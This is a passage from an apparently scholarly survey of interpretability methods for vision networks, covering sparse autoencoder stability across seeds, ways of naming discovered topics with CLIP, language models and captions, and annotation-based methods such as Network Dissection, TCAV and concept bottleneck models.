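| PCA | The factors are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and have perpendicular directions |
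| Independent component analysis (ICA) | The factors are independent, and at most one follows a bell curve |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Each factor changes different pixels, and the network ignores changes unrelated to the factors |
| Independent mechanisms | As above, but the changes need only be perpendicular, with relative sizes that differ between images |

Without the last condition in the table, one factor could control the left half of a sky and another the right half, always with equal strength. Factors for the upper and lower halves would fit just as well.

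Leemann and colleagues tested these methods on a classifier of simple 3D scenes, using a score that is 1 if each discovered direction matches exactly one factor. With independent factors, ICA scored 0.65. When two of the factors were correlated, ICA's score fell to 0.31, and their disjoint-mechanisms method scored 0.39. Visual patterns such as rabbits and grass are also correlated, so even methods with a guarantee may recover them poorly. ACE and the method of Yeh and colleagues have no such guarantee.

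For SAEs, the main assumption is sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE with a large enough dictionary can recover the true features if they are so rare that hardly any vector contains more than one. Almost every patch would then have to be pure, whereas many SAEs have dozens or hundreds of active features per patch. The dictionary entries of ordinary SAEs may also be too similar for the weights to be unique, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

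### Matching two sets of topics

Without a guarantee, one can repeat the fit and compare. The order of the topics is arbitrary, so each topic needs a partner in the other run. Suppose two runs find three topics each, with these cosine similarities:

| | Run 2, topic A | Run 2, topic B | Run 2, topic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, grass | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Run 1, head | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Run 1, ear | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

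If we pair each topic in run 1 with its closest match in run 2, the average similarity is 0.87, and all three topics seem to recur at a cut-off of 0.7. But head and ear have the same closest match, so run 2 may have merged them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is grass–A, head–C and ear–B. The average drops to 0.75, and only two of the three topics pass the cut-off.

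The two approaches usually give similar results for SAEs. The 0.7 cut-off is a convention, but it is far above chance. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, note that two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035. Even the best match among 16,384 random directions would typically be below 0.2.

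### How much SAEs differ

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, 30% were shared. When they trained the smaller SAE with nine seeds, about 35% of the features appeared in only one run.

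Some of these unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples deliberately, and shared features had better descriptions on average, but a topic that is easy to describe can still fail to appear in another run.

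Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more finely by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10%, the unstable features, appeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

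The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and this still did much less damage to both. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Each SAE seems to divide this region along different lines.

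They reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, but doesn't show that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. If the explanation is right, an analyst should describe the whole region instead of naming individual features in it.

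Recurrence between seeds can also help distinguish a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic feature descriptions could still score well.

### Anchoring topics in real activations

Vision SAEs also find different topics in different runs. Fel and colleagues compared methods on DINOv2, using 2,000 topics and four seeds. They defined stability as the average cosine similarity between topics from different runs after the best one-to-one matching.

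| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Similarity of the two closest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

(The two NMF variants can handle negative activations.) Fel and colleagues take TopK's average score of 0.54 to mean that roughly half the topics reappear in another run and half are new. It could also mean that every topic changed somewhat, although Paulo and Belrose did find two distinct groups in language models.

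An ordinary SAE can place its dictionary entries anywhere in the activation space. An archetypal SAE builds each entry as a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Using every patch vector would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce more than 250 million of them to 32,000 k-means centres. The relaxed version adds a small correction:

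D = WC + Λ

C contains the cluster centres and stays fixed. Training adjusts the averaging weights W and the correction Λ, whose size is limited. The correction is needed because averages of these centres cannot reach the most extreme activations.

The relaxed version is much more stable than the TopK SAE and explains almost as much variance. It also recovered known objects from artificial collages more accurately, at 94% on DINOv2 compared with 81% for TopK. Each collage showed four objects from a set of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

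One drawback is the extra computation. Besides the clustering, 2,000 entries require 64 million averaging weights, whereas an ordinary decoder for DINOv2's 768 channels has about 1.5 million. Another drawback is that some topics are nearly parallel. These are also easier to match, which may account for part of the gain in stability. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each entry starts as a particular k-means centre. If all four runs used the same centres in the same order, they began with identical dictionaries, and some of the agreement would come from this shared start. Recomputing the centres for every seed would show whether it did.

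An alternative is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires training several SAEs instead of one, but it selects directly for topics that another run is likely to find.

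Small factorisations can be fairly stable without any of this. Hossain and colleagues measured the instability of three methods on a ResNet-50 with two ImageNet classes. K-means scored 0.01, NMF 0.09 and PCA 0.28. But k-means also had the largest reconstruction error, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method.

### The number of topics

Analysts usually set the number of topics themselves, and a different number gives different topics. Reconstruction error can't settle the choice, because adding a topic never makes the best fit worse. For text, *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) uses anchor words to choose the number of topics and to label each one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one can identify the smallest set of features behind the data without knowing its size. The proof requires each data point to contain only a few features, among other conditions,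 so the choice of number still depends on assumptions about the data.

A larger dictionary may split a broad topic into more specific ones, and a smaller one may merge separate topics, as happened with the two animal heads in the three-channel example. This complicates comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. If a topic splits into two equal, perpendicular parts, each has a similarity of 0.71 to the original and just passes the usual cut-off. With three such parts, each similarity is 0.58, which is below the cut-off, so the original topic seems to be missing.

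Larger dictionaries also tend to be less stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction fell as they added features, perhaps because there are more ways to divide the same material. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights in a TopK SAE, and the fraction of features shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, counting only features still in use. But the penalty had eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in one SAE. The number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

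Fitting several sizes with several seeds is therefore safer than searching for one correct size. A topic that recurs across seeds and sizes is a better candidate for a name than one that appears in a single fit. Rocchi and colleagues suggest choosing the size and sparsity at which an SAE best recovers a set of annotated concepts. This provides an external standard, but only for properties that someone has already annotated.

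## Giving topics names

A topic that recurs across runs still needs a name before people can discuss it. A text topic's most likely words usually suggest a name, but a visual topic consists only of a direction in a layer and the patches that score highest on it, so naming it is a separate step. *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (Bykov, 2026) treats labelling as a separate stage from analysing a network's units and explaining its decisions.

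A name is a claim about which images activate the topic. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that people should be able to tell from a good description which inputs activate a unit strongly and which don't. This is a higher standard than fitting a few examples, and each naming method tends to fall short of it in a different way.

### Looking at the top patches

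The simplest way to name a topic is to show a person the patches where it is strongest and ask what the patches have in common. This is practical for a few dozen topics but not for a large SAE.

The typical error is a name that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to pets. Of six animal pictures, the two of dogs and the one of a cat activate the unit, but those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo do not.

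| Name | Active pictures that fit the name | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three active pictures has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", because both names fit all of them. People should also see pictures that don't activate the topic, here a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, which rule out "animal". Checking only whether pictures of the named thing activate the topic isn't enough either, because "dog" and "cat" then score as well as "pet". The overlap is the number of pictures that both activate the topic and fit the name, divided by the number that do either, and it reaches 1 only for the right name.

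### Choosing the nearest phrase

CLIP can score how well a picture matches a phrase, so software can name a topic by searching a list of phrases for the best match to its patches. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) did this for topics found with Yeh and colleagues' method. For each topic, they took the 100 best-matching images and cropped each to the receptive field with the highest topic score. They used CLIP to compare the crops with 20,000 common English words, averaged the CLIP vectors of the best-fitting words, and used the word nearest to the average as the name.

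The first test of this naming method used directions that stood for known classes. For nine of ten classes of small photos, the names were reasonable, such as "aircraft" for aeroplanes and "sailing" for ships. The direction for frogs was named "mating", and "frog" was only the fifth-best word. For handwritten digits, the best match for the digit one was "makefile", a term from programming.

These mistakes are common because the search always returns the nearest phrase, even if nothing on the list is close. For example, it matched "inbox" and "incorporate" to a topic that appeared to show the colour white. Setting a minimum score would let the software leave topics with no close match unnamed.

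The choice of pictures also affects the name. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a network on photos of dark cats and light dogs, then named a topic that was important for "cat". The best word was "nightlife" with whole photos and "ferries" with the strongest crops from any photo. With crops from the photos that matched the topic best overall, it was "darkness", which fits the bias built into the data. In an early layer of another network, whole photos produced "insects" and "underwater", while crops produced "verde" and "blue". The colours are much more plausible, because a unit that early has a receptive field a few dozen pixels wide at most.

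The separate search is unnecessary if the network itself handles both pictures and text. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP whose features are already sparse, then names each feature with the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619. The top words and top images agreed for most features. The "dog" and "cat" features also responded to logos and to pictures of written words. This method doesn't work for an ordinary image classifier, which can't process text.

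### Asking a language model

A multimodal language model can write a new description instead of choosing one from a list. Choi and Lim gave GPT-4o the images that most activated each SAE feature, with the active region marked, and asked for a short description. They used these descriptions only to help people read the results, and sorted the features into target, context and bias groups without them. A wrong description can therefore mislead a reader without changing which features count as biases.

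In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA to caption each square of a 4×4 grid over an image. The language model Gemma then used the captions from five top images and the feature's activation in each square to infer what the strongly active squares had in common.

The typical error is vagueness, and most of the most common terms in Gemma's explanations were generic. The captions probably contributed to this. One feature scored 5 out of 10 on a square of grass, 6 on sky and 3 on a bird's wing. The prompt had asked LLaVA to describe texture, shapes and colours, and all three captions mentioned textures and shapes. A model looking for what such captions have in common can find something unrelated to the feature.

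### Learning names from captions

Captions of whole images can also supply names, without anyone choosing top patches. Girrbach and Akata learn how likely each SAE feature is to "emit" each word. They keep the SAE fixed and model the words w₁, w₂, … of an image's caption D as

P(D) = ∏ₙ [π · P₀(wₙ) + (1 − π) · Σₖ θₖ · P(wₙ | k)]

Here θₖ is feature k's share of the image's total activation, and P(w | k) is the probability that feature k emits word w. The background term P₀(w) is the frequency of word w across all captions. Each word comes from the background with probability π, set to 0.3, and otherwise from one of the active features. Training adjusts P(w | k) to maximize the probability of the actual captions, and each feature's most likely words serve as its name.

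The background term keeps common words from dominating these lists. Suppose "light" makes up 2% of all caption words and an image's active features give it a probability of 1%. The background contributes 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 and the features contribute 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, so the background accounts for almost half of the word's probability. If "beak" makes up 0.02% of caption words and the features give it a probability of 3%, the background accounts for only 0.3% of the word's probability. Girrbach and Akata also give less weight in training to words that occur in many captions. On text collections, their coherence scores were similar for π from 0.2 to 0.5, but they did not report this comparison for images.

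A feature may still get words that belong to other features in the same images. A caption describes the whole image, so if beaches and turtles usually appear together, the beach feature may emit "turtle". If two features always have equal shares, the equation depends only on the sum of their word probabilities, so the captions can't be used to determine which feature should emit which word.

The equation also almost inevitably gives common, uninformative words to features that are hard to describe. If captions have the same word frequencies whether or not a feature is active, the best fit without the extra word weights is P(w | k) = P₀(w), because 0.3 · P₀ + 0.7 · P₀ = P₀. The feature can't be left without words, because its probabilities must add up to one. Giving common words less weight changes the list but doesn't make it informative. Girrbach and Akata suggest that such features are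 one reason their image topics have more similar word lists than those of some rival methods, though they don't count these features. One could detect them by comparing P(w | k) with P₀(w), and leave a feature unnamed if the two are close.

The word lists can also fail to describe the items in which a topic is active. In a test on text, the language model Phi-4 judged only 38% of the SAE topics active in a document to be relevant to it, compared with 29% for the best rival method. Girrbach and Akata explain that active topics are often broad. They also warn that any bias in the captions can pass into the names. For example, if a captioning model used "woman" too often for photos of kitchens, the word would appear in the kitchen topic's list.

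### Putting the names in first

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the usual order. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), starts from phrases and finds a direction for each one. It uses the factorisation A ≈ ZD, where Z contains the weights and D the topics:

1. For each class, the language model GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove generic terms, near-duplicates and phrases that give away the class name.
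2. For each position in the layer's grid, the software draws a small red circle at that place on the photo. CLIP scores the marked photo against every phrase.
3. These scores become Z and stay fixed. The fit adjusts only D, which has one direction per phrase and no negative entries, to minimise the squared error.
4. For a new photo, D stays fixed and a least-squares fit finds the weights from the network's activations. CLIP isn't involved in this step.

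The phrases therefore fix the weights during fitting, and the dictionary follows from them. The three-channel example shows how even faint differences in CLIP's scores can be enough. Take a photo with a grass patch (0, 2, 1) and a rabbit-head patch (3, 0, 1), and suppose CLIP gives these scores:

| Phrase | Score at grass patch | Score at head patch | Resulting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green grass" | 0.28 | 0.24 | (0, 4.1, 1.9) |
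| "long ears" | 0.24 | 0.28 | (6.2, 0, 1.9) |

The resulting directions are almost exactly proportional to grass and rabbit head. But if CLIP had scored each phrase slightly higher at the wrong patch, the fit would have produced the same two directions with their names swapped and the same reconstruction error.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, using 25 topics per class for every method. The last row shows results for ordinary NMF, run on the same activations as LAD but with the weights learned instead of fixed by phrases.

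| Method | Predictions preserved | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 100.0% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| NMF without phrases | 100.0% | 0.942 | 0.507 |

When the researchers added topics back, LAD's restored the predictions best, and when they removed topics, only FACE did better than LAD. This is a strong result for a method that never uses the classifier's output during fitting. LAD fits a class in 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.6 for FACE, but first takes about 21 seconds per class to prepare the phrases and CLIP scores.

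Without the phrases, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Akash and colleagues conclude that language steers the fit towards directions that matter to the classifier. They may be right, but fixing the weights to any set of smooth maps might have some of the same effect. Repeating the fit with phrases written for an unrelated class would separate the two explanations. This control matters because random phrases did surprisingly well in the bottleneck models of Wang and Paschke.

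None of the numbers in the table depend on whether the names are right. Swapping the labels "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" after the fit would leave every score unchanged. The evidence for the names is a set of example pictures, in which the topic named "maple neck" falls on the guitar's neck across photos. Akash and colleagues did not test the names on people.

In some of their own further experiments, the names marked the wrong part of the image. On photos of skin lesions, "skin irregularity" formed a ring around a mole and left out its pigmented centre, which is what a dermatologist would examine. LAD still had the best deletion score of the three methods tested there, although it was only 0.418. On a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. The language model had supplied "cold blooded" as a fact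 about crocodiles, and the fit had to give it a direction even though it isn't visible in a photo.

### Patterns without a ready phrase

A method that starts from phrases can find only patterns that the language model listed. GPT-4o-mini's lists include backgrounds, such as "crowd in the background" for basketball, so LAD can detect some shortcuts a classifier might take. It is less likely to detect shortcuts that nobody would associate with the class, such as a photographer's watermark or the pattern that linked fish to ambulances.

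Least squares spreads the missing pattern's activation over the available phrases, just as a mixture of the two rabbit-photo topics, grass and rabbit head, reconstructed a bobcat's head. With names attached, the explanation would list "green grass" and "long ears" with no sign that either might be wrong. This is worse than an unnamed topic, which would at least prompt someone to look at the pictures.

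FACE's deletion score on ImageNet is 0.037 higher, which may roughly indicate how much is lost by requiring topics to have names. Akash and colleagues attribute the lead to directions that affect the decision but that people can't interpret, and they consider losing some of these acceptable in exchange for names. The difference is small, and it isn't a clean measure of the loss because the two methods also differ in other ways. The trade may be reasonable for a report to a doctor, but the uninterpretable directions are what would most interest someone looking for unknown faults in the classifier. A sensible compromise would be to fit named topics first, then search for unnamed ones in whatever activation the named topics fail to reconstruct.

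### Testing a name on new images

The most direct way to check a name is to generate pictures of the named thing and see whether they activate the topic. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for single units in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, but the same test works for any direction. They gave each proposed name to an image generator and counted how many of the pictures activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photos did. For one unit, whose top images suggested two plausible names, 98% of the pictures of a "curly dense coat" passed, but only 26% of the pictures of "small round beards" did.

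For a ResNet-50, names from six earlier methods passed between 45% and 58% of the time on average. This is far above the 1% expected of ordinary photos, so automatic names are informative, but many still fail. Ji and colleagues report 86% for their own method, but this covers only the names left after discarding every name that scored below the initial average. Discarding bad names is good practice, but it always raises the average. If four names score 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, their average is 60%, and dropping the two below it raises the average to 85%. Without this step, Ji and colleagues' method scored 73%, still ahead of the others, although it also leaves out units that lack a clear preference.

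This check also favours names that are too narrow, as "dog" was for the pet unit. A complete test also checks whether the images that activate the topic fit the name. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures by randomly deleting half of the correct labels, or adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score changed. Only five measures passed, including correlation and the overlap used in the pet example.

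Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether a feature's name is good enough to predict its activations. They gave Gemma the name and the captions of ten new images, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random, and had it predict the activation in each square of the grid. They did this for up to 200 features in each of 27 SAEs, covering three designs, three networks and three image collections. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over the nine SAEs of each design. The matching-pursuit design picks features one at a time and subtracts what each explains before picking the next.

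| SAE design | Features active per patch | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 |

The names capture something about the features, because shuffling the captions in one setting reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about zero. But they leave most of the features' behaviour unexplained. No SAE had an average correlation above 0.43, and a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12% of the variation in activations.

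The SAEs themselves may be part of the problem. Of their 12,288 features, about 2,500 were active per patch in the TopK SAEs and about 6,000 in the L1 ones, so they were hardly sparse. The captions may also have lost the relevant detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. On the other hand, sampling that mixes top images with random ones failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. In a small survey, people did slightly worse than Gemma at the same task on two features, which both people and Gemma had named "branches" and "water". The low scores are therefore probably not due to Gemma alone, but two features are too few to be sure.

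Newly generated pictures differ in many ways besides the named property. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by editing one property of an existing photo, for example by changing a bird's plain breast to a spotted one. They had first matched SAE features to properties that people had marked in ordinary photos. If the matches were right, the "spotted" features should switch on after the edit and the "plain" features should switch off.

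Good matches often failed this test. As the dictionaries of TopK SAEs on birds grew, they matched the marked properties better, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In a second set of pairs, made by removing an object from a busy scene, match quality hardly predicted the response, or even predicted it in the wrong direction. A feature that matches "umbrella" might be responding to wet streets, and removing the umbrella from the photo would reveal this. The test only works for properties that someone has marked and that an image editor can change convincingly.

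### Fluent names and understanding

A name's fluency comes from the system that wrote it, so a fluent name may not explain the topic. GPT-4o will produce a well-formed phrase for almost any set of pictures. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, descriptions of features from a GPT-2 with random weights could score well. "Small round beards" and "curly dense coat" are equally fluent, and only the new pictures distinguished them.

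Even an accurate name doesn't show that the network uses the topic. When Ji and colleagues switched off a ResNet-50 unit that responds to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives. Knowing what activates the unit and which classes depend on it lets someone predict mistakes. For example, the network may struggle with a cat whose eyes are closed. If the network still classified such a photo correctly, the name might be right, but the account of how the network recognises cats would need revision.

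## Comparison with concepts defined by human annotation

Annotation-first methods search a network for concepts that people have already labeled in a set of images. Each concept they find has a name from the start and can be checked against those labels.

### Matching channels to marked regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the channels of convolutional networks with Broden, a collection of images that combines five older datasets. Broden has marks for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the marks show exactly which pixels belong to it. The method handles one channel at a time:

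1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of each image and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the marked region for every concept, and label the channel with the concept that overlaps it most.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

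IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the channel's region in an image, L is the region marked for the concept, and the sums run over the images. Suppose the channel's regions cover 10,000 pixels in total, people have marked 20,000 pixels as grass, and 6,000 pixels are in both. The union is then 24,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. This is the same overlap as in the pet unit example, but with pixels instead of pictures. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its IoU is above 0.04.

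The fixed threshold limits how high the score can go, so that cut-off is stricter than it looks. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the channel's region covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if the region lies entirely inside the marks. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't reach 0.04. (These limits are approximate, because the sums leave out images with no marks for that type of concept.) The measure therefore suits small things such as lamps and wheels better than large areas such as sky or grass.

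Bau and colleagues checked the labels for AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 images with a channel's active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with descriptions that people had written earlier for 194 of the 256 channels. For those channels, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few suitable terms for the simple patterns in that layer. Its vocabulary can also produce odd labels in later layers, such as "crosswalk" for a channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

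In another experiment, they rotated the 256 channels into 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, so the network can classify just as well, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Channels therefore match named concepts much more often than arbitrary directions do. Counting detectors captures this difference, which is an advantage over completeness, since completeness can be high for random directions.

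### Combining channels and combining labels

Labelling one channel at a time assumes that each concept has its own channel. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) dropped this assumption in *Net2Vec*. For each concept, they learned a weight for every channel in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the thresholded maps would reproduce the marked region. Like a topic, the result has one number per channel, but the numbers are fitted to human annotations.

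In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best single channel for 76% of concepts. It was at least as good at detecting whether an image contained the concept for 88%. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or were very small in the images. A modest number of channels was usually enough. Outlining worked best with 8 channels for parts and materials, and with 16 for objects. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-channel version as one of its baselines. Channels also contributed to several concepts each, including one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

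Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, also used single channels but combined the labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single labels and repeatedly extends the ten best formulas. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Part of this rise is automatic, because the search can keep a shorter formula when a longer one doesn't score higher.

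The longer formulas can still correct a misleading name. Network Dissection labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten labels raised the IoU to 0.17 by adding pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excluding football fields. The channel evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things and that the other 88 channels each had a common theme. For 28 of those 88, the theme was visible in the images but not obvious from the words in the formula. For example, the things in the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, which nobody had marked in Broden. A method that starts from annotations had therefore found an unannotated pattern, but someone had to look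 at the images to recognise it, as they would with any unnamed topic.

### From example images to a class score

None of these methods tests whether a concept affects the network's answer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV to do so. TCAV also needs much less annotation, because people only have to collect example images.

1. Collect images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
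2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept's side, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each image of a class, calculate S = ∇h · v, the rate at which the class score h rises as the activations move along v.
4. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive.

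A score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras would mean that a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80% of zebra photos.

Any two sets of images produce a direction, even if the "concept" is a random collection. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed the concept "dotted" in a layer where it had scored highly.

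The TCAV paper also describes an experiment in which the answer could be checked. Four networks were trained on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each photo. The word always named the class for one network and was less reliable for the others. Accuracy on photos without captions then showed how much each network relied on the picture. TCAV gave similar results. The picture mattered more than the caption for cabs in every network, while for cucumbers the picture's importance varied with the reliability of the captions. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from these networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The agreement between TCAV and the accuracy test is good evidence that TCAV can show which of several known concepts matters more to a network.

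The choice of comparison images matters, however. In the three-channel example, grass has the vector (0, 2, 1), a rabbit's head (3, 0, 1) and a bobcat's head (1, 0, 4), and the channel weights for the class "rabbit" are (1, 0.5, −1). If each set contains only one kind of patch, the direction of the widest-margin classifier is the concept patch's vector minus the comparison patch's vector.

| Concept | Comparison images | Direction | Effect on rabbit score |
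|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Rabbit heads | (−3, 2, 0) | −2 |
| Grass | Bobcat heads | (−1, 2, −3) | +3 |

The first direction leads away from rabbit heads as well as towards grass, so it lowers the rabbit score. The second leads away from bobcat heads and raises the score. Using random images reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because random images also have typical contents, such as people and buildings.

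The example also shows a weakness in counting signs. The class score is linear from this layer onwards, so S is the same for every photo and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A tiny positive effect scores 1, the same as a large one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages S over the images instead of counting its signs.

### Building the concepts into the network

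TCAV and Network Dissection can fail because the network never learned the concept in question. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by training the network to use annotated concepts. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, train each unit to predict its concept, and compute the final answer from those units alone. The two stages can be trained separately or together. Joint training minimises

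task error + λ · concept error

where λ sets how closely the units must follow the annotations. The main attraction is that a user can intervene. If the model mistakes an artefact in a knee x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

Koh and colleagues tested this on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the test photos, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It predicted 3.1% of the attributes wrongly, while linear classifiers on the ordinary network's activations got 9.3% wrong. Both attribute error rates look better than they are because, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains, wing colour becomes a separate yes-or-no concept for each colour, so "no" is usually right.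 The gap still shows that the ordinary network represented the attributes less clearly. But the bottleneck model is a different network, so its attributes do not explain how the ordinary one recognises birds.

The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced each bird's annotations with the majority vote for its species. If more than half of the crows are annotated as having black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of view. A model could therefore predict the attributes correctly by identifying the species and outputting the attributes assigned to it, without using the wings.

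*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the true concepts reach only about 37% accuracy on these birds, whereas bottleneck models usually exceed 70%. The 37% presumably refers to annotations of individual photos, because one of Koh and colleagues' models, whose second stage learned species from the majority-vote lists alone, was 76% accurate. If so, about half of the usual accuracy depends on information that annotators did not record for the particular photo.

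### What annotation adds and what it misses

Annotation is most useful when experts already know what should matter. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the signs doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For grade 1, a sign of more advanced disease also scored fairly high, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight. A topic method might have found the same pattern, but someone would still have needed to recognise it in photos of retinas.

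However, the doctors' list contains only medical signs, so testing the concepts on it would not reveal whether the model also relied on a tint from one clinic's camera. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Broden, where a channel that matches a missing concept will not score well even if its meaning is clear to a person. A low score may therefore mean that Broden lacks the concept rather than that the channel is meaningless.

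How much work annotation takes depends on the method. Recording 112 attributes for every bird photo takes 1.3 million yes-or-no answers, and outlining objects pixel by pixel takes even longer. TCAV can work with 30 images per concept from a search engine. Labour is therefore a much stronger objection to human annotation when testing thousands of concepts than when testing five.

Topic methods only postpone the work of human annotation, because someone still has to name the topics and test their coherence. But an analyst can limit that work to topics that affect the network's decisions.

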